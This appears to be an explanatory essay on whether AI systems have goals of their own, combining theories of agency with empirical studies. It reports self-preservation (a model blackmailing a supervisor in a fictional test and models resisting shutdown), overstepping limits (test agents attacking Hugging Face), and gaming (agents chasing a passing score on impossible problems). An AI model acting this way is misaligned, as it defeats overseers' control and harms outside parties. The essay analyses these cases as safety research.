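A mother who goes hungry in a famine so that her children can eat is a problem for the theory that a system's own goals are those that help it maintain itself. Feeding them is her own goal if any goal is ever a person's own. Defenders can say that she is maintaining more than her body, such as her way of life or her habits as a parent. But if maintaining a way of life counts, a chess club might also have goals of its own, and the comparison with a bacterium no longer explains much. The theory also implies that software without anything like a metabolism can't have goals of its own, even if it has kept engineers away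 from the gate for a long time.

### A profile in place of a verdict

Leonard Dung has proposed describing systems along several dimensions instead of drawing a single line between agents and everything else. The dimensions are how goal-directed a system is, how autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it can plan and whether it acts for reasons. Two systems can then differ in several ways without one being more of an agent overall.

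Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, develop a similar idea with seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. They place a sponge larva low on most of these, since it can swim towards light, dodge a threat and find a place on the reef, but can't plan. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks for dust also scores low, but they see little reason to deny that either is a modest agent. Systems that recognise handwritten digits or work out protein structures don't usually count as agents, because they only predict and classify.

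The list helps show what a predictor lacks. "Expectation" here means assigning expected values to possible actions, which requires goals as well as a representation of the world. The flood program that only prints probabilities is strong on representation and learned well during training. But it has no goals, so it can't have expectation in this sense, and without expectation it has no basis for a decision.

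A profile is more informative than a yes or no, but somebody still has to decide which capacities matter for the question. A profile also doesn't settle when a goal is the system's own. The capacity closest to settling this is autonomy, which Chai and Railton define as using the other capacities without outside control. They note that people still set most of the goals of AI agents, as a passenger sets the destination of a driverless car, whereas humans and other animals can revise even their final goals.

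### Four machines

The table applies the tests to a chess engine with a handwritten scoring rule, a weather model that learned from old records, a base model, and the network that learned Sokoban through reinforcement learning.

| A goal is the system's own if it... | Chess engine | Weather model | Base model | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| predicts behaviour well (Dennett) | Yes | No | For its characters | Yes |
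| comes from the system's own learning (Dretske) | No | On a loose reading | On a loose reading | Yes |
| comes from learning what its outputs lead to (Butlin) | No | No | No | Yes |
| stays fixed and organises later plans (Bratman) | No, it searches again at each move | No | No | Perhaps, within one puzzle |
| has the agent's endorsement (Frankfurt) | No | No | No | No |
| comes from keeping itself going (Barandiaran) | No | No | No | No |

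Dennett and Dretske disagree about the chess engine because Dennett doesn't consider how it came to play as it does. Programmers could replace its handwritten rule with one that it learned by playing against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did. If the new engine played the same moves as the old one, Dennett's answer would stay the same, while Dretske and Butlin would say that the engine had acquired a goal.

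The base model's results depend on whether one is asking about the network or a character it writes. We can easily predict Mara, the saboteur in the thriller, by assuming she wants to flood the town, but we can't easily predict the network that writes her by assuming it wants the same. List argues that agency belongs to the whole choosing system and not to the computer that runs it, just as it belongs to a person and not to her brain. If so, a character can have goals even if the network running her has none. A character could also write that she endorses her goals, but this would at most meet Frankfurt's condition for the character, not for the network.

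The weather model passes only Dretske's test, and only if being corrected for mistakes is enough to pass it. Its goal would then be accuracy, because the corrections never favoured one kind of weather over another.

The Sokoban network does best of the four, but it fails Frankfurt's test for the same reason a toddler does, and it fails Barandiaran's because nothing happens to the network when a box gets stuck in a corner. Anyone who thinks a toddler's wish for a biscuit is her own has reason to discount the failure on Frankfurt's test, but the failure on Barandiaran's will seem decisive to those who think only living things can have a stake in what happens.

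These theories seldom conflict when applied to people, because a person's goals usually have all these features at once. A mother who wants her children to do well, for example, has learned what helps them, plans around that wish, and is glad to have it, and others can use it to predict what she will do. Machines can have one of the features without the rest, so our judgements about people don't tell us which feature makes a goal the system's own.

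Whether a flood program's goal is its own may not matter much to the town downstream. A program with a standing goal would have a reason to stop the engineer from draining the reservoir even if it failed every test in the table. Ownership matters more when someone later has to decide whether to blame the program or the authority that built it for the damage.

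## What the choices of language models show

Researchers can test whether a language model has a stable goal without first deciding what would make the goal its own. They can give a model thousands of tasks and questions, changing one detail at a time, and compare the results for small and large models. If capable systems tend to acquire goals, stronger models should pursue their goals more consistently than weaker ones. Most of the models in these studies were chatbots, so even a clear trend could come from post-training rather than from learning to predict.

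### Effort on an assigned task

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tries to distinguish these cases. It defines goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its abilities and resources to achieve a given goal. A weak model can therefore get the highest score if it makes full use of what it has.

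In the spring of 2025 they tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks. One task was to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. The model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading was typically off by about 10%, so a careful builder would take several and average them. The researchers also gave each model the measuring job by itself. From its errors there, they worked out how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully while building. The score is

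goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

Suppose two blocks picked at random make a tower 15 cm tall on average. A model that measures well enough to reach 16.8 cm, but builds towers of 16.2 cm, scores 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67. A model that measures less accurately and could reach only 15.9 cm scores 1 if it builds towers of that height.

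Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and built a poor arrangement anyway. No model appeared fully goal-directed on this task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the researchers couldn't be certain they fell short.

Another task was to plan and build two towers of nearly equal height. One move in five went wrong at random, and the program sometimes interrupted with an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. No model did this perfectly, but the same two models did nearly as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were excellent at building a specified arrangement when that was the only task, yet they did no better than the others on the full task. Among these eight models, the more skilful ones didn't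 reliably make fuller use of their skill.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. But encouragement didn't close the gap between how well it did and how well it could do.

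The method assumes that a model which can do each part of a task can also work out how to combine them. A model that can't will look unmotivated when its actual problem is poor planning. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right idea, although on three of the four main tasks they all needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. Rajcic and Søgaard, who doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, accept that separating willingness from ability could in theory answer some of their objections. Researchers still couldn't use it to determine which of several similar goals a model is pursuing.

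*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also warns against mistaking a lack of ability for the lack of a goal. It proposes to read an agent's beliefs and plans from its internal activity and compare them with what the agent does. This could distinguish an agent that walks away from its target because it is wrong about the target's location from one that isn't trying to reach it.

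All of this concerns task goals, since Everitt and colleagues measured only how hard the models pursued the goals given in their prompts. They point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would compete with careful measuring. That tendency would count as a standing goal if it is a goal rather than a habit.

The experiments are also no longer recent, and they covered only one toy world. The researchers left out models that reason at length before answering, because those models often made up the environment's replies.

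### Do larger models choose more consistently?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences in language models that did not come from the prompt. They described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders to cancel out any tendency to pick the first option.

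A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the researchers gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ. The chance that the model chooses outcome x over outcome y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ(k) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below k. If x has an average utility of 2, y has an average of 1, and σ² is 0.5 for both, the number in brackets is 1 and the formula predicts that the model will choose x 84% of the time.

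The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models were also less prone to circular preferences like those the flood program got from the three departments' cost rules. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for every answer.

The larger models resembled expected utility maximisers in other ways too. They came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results, and they tended to rate an intermediate situation by where it was likely to lead. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, a rate that is more impressive if each question had many options.

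Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". They fitted utility functions to some of the models' choices and then used them to predict others, so their result is more than the trivial one that some utility function fits whatever a system does. But a model could also give consistent answers because it was good at predicting how a thoughtful person would answer, and its answers would become more consistent as its predictions improved.

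The researchers also found that models' fitted utilities became more similar as the models grew, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the reason. Yudkowsky and Soares expect forecasts to converge but think goals can still differ. If they are right, the convergence suggests that the models' answers are partly forecasts of what people would say. It doesn't prove this, since similar data and post-training could also have given the models similar preferences.

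A standing goal has to persist when the context changes, but Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that many of the preferences language models state change with the form of the question. They put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They sometimes reversed the order of the possible answers or asked for an answer's number instead of its text. These changes don't affect the meaning of the question, yet they often changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries.

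They also asked the models to judge pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone, for example by stressing the individual or the group. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed the ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions. Changing the model's role from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach also changed the ratings on three dimensions, although these roles don't seem to call for different tastes in letters.

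One of their experiments re-examined a striking claim by Mazeika and colleagues. GPT-4o's forced choices had implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two scales:

| Scale | GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|
| Four points, with no neutral option | Favoured some countries over others |
| Five points, with a neutral option | "No preference" in every comparison |

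They conclude that the unequal valuation came from how the question was asked. Mazeika and colleagues had partly anticipated this, noting that the model might deny favouring one country if asked outright. They think a large set of forced choices reveals preferences that a direct question misses, much as a person who claims to have no favourite child may still give one more attention. The neutral answer may be what post-training taught GPT-4o to say about a sensitive subject.

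Unequal numbers would make a better test. If GPT-4o is indifferent between saving ten people in one country and ten in another, it should choose eleven over ten, whichever country the eleven live in. If it chose the ten, Mazeika and colleagues would have strong evidence that it is not indifferent. If it instead kept answering "no preference", like Thornley's woman with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, it would have a gap in its preferences that a utility function fitted to forced choices would not show.

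The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A model can rank outcomes consistently within one question format and still change its ranking when the format changes. Khan and colleagues didn't repeat the main test with 500 outcomes, and they allow that preferences may be stable in some settings. So the evidence for standing goals is mixed. Larger models give more consistent answers within a single format, but the same preferences may not guide a model that is writing software or booking a flight.

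### Random mistakes and consistent ones

A goal also leaves traces in mistakes. If a model is working towards the wrong target, its errors should tend in the same direction every time. If it is merely unreliable, they should scatter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask what kind of failures to expect from more capable systems. They divide a model's error into a systematic part and a random part:

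error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right setting for a dam's gate is 50% open, and an engineer asks three programs for the setting many times:

| Settings the program gives | Bias² | Variance | Random share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | 100 | 0 | 0% |
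| 40% half the time, 60% half the time | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 50% half the time, 70% half the time | 100 | 100 | 50% |

The first two programs are equally inaccurate, but only the first behaves as if it were aiming for a different setting.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two of OpenAI's reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its errors became.

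Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. The researchers therefore compared long and short attempts at the same question. The random share was higher in the longer attempts, although accuracy was about the same. But a model may reason for longer because its answer was already uncertain, so this doesn't show that long reasoning makes a model erratic. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, the random share fell slightly for all except Claude Sonnet 4. This supports the idea that length is mostly a sign of uncertainty.

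On easy questions, random error made up a smaller share of the total error in larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their systematic error shrank faster than their random error. They seemed to learn what to aim for sooner than they learned to keep aiming for it over many steps.

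In a survey, one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by how coherently they behaved. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This is weak evidence, because the survey measured only people's opinions, and a clever person's aims may be harder for others to identify.

A model can become more reliable even as the random share of its error rises. If a small model has a systematic error of 60 and a random error of 40, and a larger one has 5 and 15, the random share goes up from 40% to 75%, but both kinds of error are much smaller. Someone who relied on the larger model to pursue a goal would find it steadier than the small one.

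The findings of Hägele and colleagues and of Mazeika and colleagues are therefore more compatible than they first appear. Mazeika and colleagues asked models for single-letter answers and found more consistency in larger models, while Hägele and colleagues studied errors over long tasks. Small deviations add up over a long task unless something corrects them. Averaging several attempts reduced the random errors in the experiments, but a system that has already opened a gate can't average that action with other attempts.

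The study mainly measures how well models pursue the tasks people set them, and it provides little evidence about hidden standing goals. A model with a hidden goal would have no reason to get a physics question wrong, so a physics exam wouldn't reveal that goal. Even consistent errors might not come from a goal, since a false belief about physics would also produce them.

Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for training that rewards the wrong thing. In their tasks, the right answer was clear and the score measured whether the model gave it. If developers reward something other than what they want, a more capable model will pursue it more accurately, and most of its error could then be systematic.

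### Tasks that a shutdown would interrupt

The standing goal that people worry about most is self-preservation, and some of Mazeika and colleagues' results seem to point to it. GPT-4o's forced choices implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Khan and colleagues retested only the comparison between countries, so their work doesn't show whether a neutral option would also make this preference disappear. But Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time Hägele and colleagues asked it a question about being disconnected. A model with a stable goal of self-preservation would presumably have answered more consistently.

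Other researchers have studied what models do when they face a shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which Claude 4 read fictional emails. From these it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The result shows that a model can produce such behaviour, but not why. A model that had learned to continue stories might have written blackmail because the emails, with their secret and deadline, resembled the plot of a thriller.

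In a 2026 study that Thorstad considers the most comprehensive so far, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) managed to carry on with the problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

Schlatter and colleagues then told the models to allow the shutdown. GPT-5 stopped resisting altogether and o3 resisted in only 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. When told to comply even if this interrupted its work, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% when the instruction put shutdown above everything else it had been told.

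When the models had no instructions about shutdown, the three most capable ones resisted it most. Two of these three also obeyed almost perfectly when told what to do. Greater capability seems to have made them better both at finishing the task and at following an instruction to abandon it, as one would expect of systems that pursue task goals well.

Thorstad accepts that the study is some evidence of resistance in current models, but gives several reasons not to infer that future systems would resist when the stakes were catastrophic. The study covers a single task in which continuing harmed nobody. Most of the lasting resistance came from Grok 4, and Thorstad thinks the results for the other twelve models could even be evidence against widespread resistance. He also cites a reanalysis at Google DeepMind.

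In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) studied a similar setup, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a run as compliant only if the model accepted the shutdown at once:

| What the model had been told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying matters more than finishing the task | 100% |
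| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. In the first row, the other 93% includes runs in which the model tried to save its work or hand in its answers early, as well as runs in which it sabotaged the shutdown, because the count is strict. When the model disobeyed instructions to comply, it always mentioned finishing the task or not losing progress in its written reasoning, and it often questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

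With the clearer instructions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied fully. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models were unsure which of two instructions took priority, and that the experiment is poor evidence of a drive to survive. The last row of the table supports their conclusion. Finishing the task would remove the reason to resist for a model with only a task goal, but not for one that wanted to survive for its own sake.

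They don't claim to have ruled out self-preservation. The clarified instructions that Schlatter and colleagues used had worked less well, and a different setup might bring the resistance back. Resistance could also be too rare to appear in a thousand runs. If a model resisted in 0.3% of runs, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no resistance in a thousand. And a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently when the shutdown is real.

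A reader of the analysis objected that it misses why the behaviour is worrying. Instrumental convergence is a concern if a system has a task that a shutdown would interrupt, even if the system doesn't value survival for its own sake, and Gemini's reasoning was about exactly that kind of interruption. On this view, the clear instructions outweighed the reasoning without removing it. Developers can't write such an instruction for every harmful shortcut that might help with a task, and training on longer tasks may strengthen the reasoning.

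In reply, one of the researchers distinguished a narrow form of the behaviour from a general one. In the narrow form, a model resists being shut down because that would stop its current task. In the general form, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. He thought the narrow form fully explained the results. The reader answered that the general form is only the narrow one repeated across many tasks by a model that reasons more.

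The reader and the researcher agree on most of the facts but are partly arguing about different kinds of goal. The experiments support the reader's claim that a task goal is enough to make a model resist, and the researcher's claim that a standing goal isn't needed to explain the results. The difference matters because an engineer can remove a task goal by changing the task or its priority, as the experimenters did. But if the reader is right about longer tasks, even a task goal could cause serious harm before anyone changed it.

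### Agents that wanted to pass

An incident outside these experiments suggests how far a group of agents may go in pursuit of a task goal. In July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand long records.

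Many of the agents had received problems that were unintentionally impossible to solve. They recognised that attacking another company was outside their task and did it anyway. OpenAI wanted the agents to solve the problems, while the agents worked towards a passing score. Solving a problem normally earns a passing score, just as the coin in CoinRun is normally at the end of the level, but an agent can pass an impossible problem only without solving it.

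Hägele and colleagues predict scattered errors on complex tasks, except when the score fails to measure what the developers want. Hundreds of agents working towards the same unintended target look more like that exception.

The agents may have had only a task goal, which they understood as passing this test. Or they may have learned during training to seek a high score in any test, which would be a standing goal. The incident doesn't show which is true, because every agent was taking the same kind of test. Some agents risked their own results to gather information for the others, which is odd for an agent that cares only about its own score. But some of those agents already believed that the scorer would reject them, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

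### Preferences about preferences

None of these studies aimed to use a theory of agency to test whether a goal belongs to the model. Mazeika and colleagues come closest, since they want people to start viewing AI systems as "genuinely possessing their own goals and values". One of their experiments is relevant to Frankfurt's idea that a person's own desires are the ones she wants to have.

The researchers described futures in which the model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and compared them with the other outcomes on their list. Larger models were more opposed to such reversals, especially when the original preference was strong. This looks like an attitude towards the model's own preferences, which Frankfurt's theory requires.

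A model's preference against having its values changed needn't be a separate goal. Someone who wants a town to stay dry has a reason to dislike a future in which she wants it flooded, because she would then be more likely to flood it. She can reason this way without judging whether her present wish is good. Bostrom expects agents to protect their final goals for the same reason. The models studied by Mazeika and colleagues only answered questions, and the researchers say that their results don't indicate that present models actively resist changes to their values.

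The researchers then changed those values. They simulated a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen to represent the public, and trained a model to match its preferences. The model's political bias fell, and the change carried over to situations that weren't part of the training. This doesn't necessarily show that the earlier values weren't the model's own. People also acquire new values from teachers and friends, and we don't usually conclude that their old values weren't theirs.
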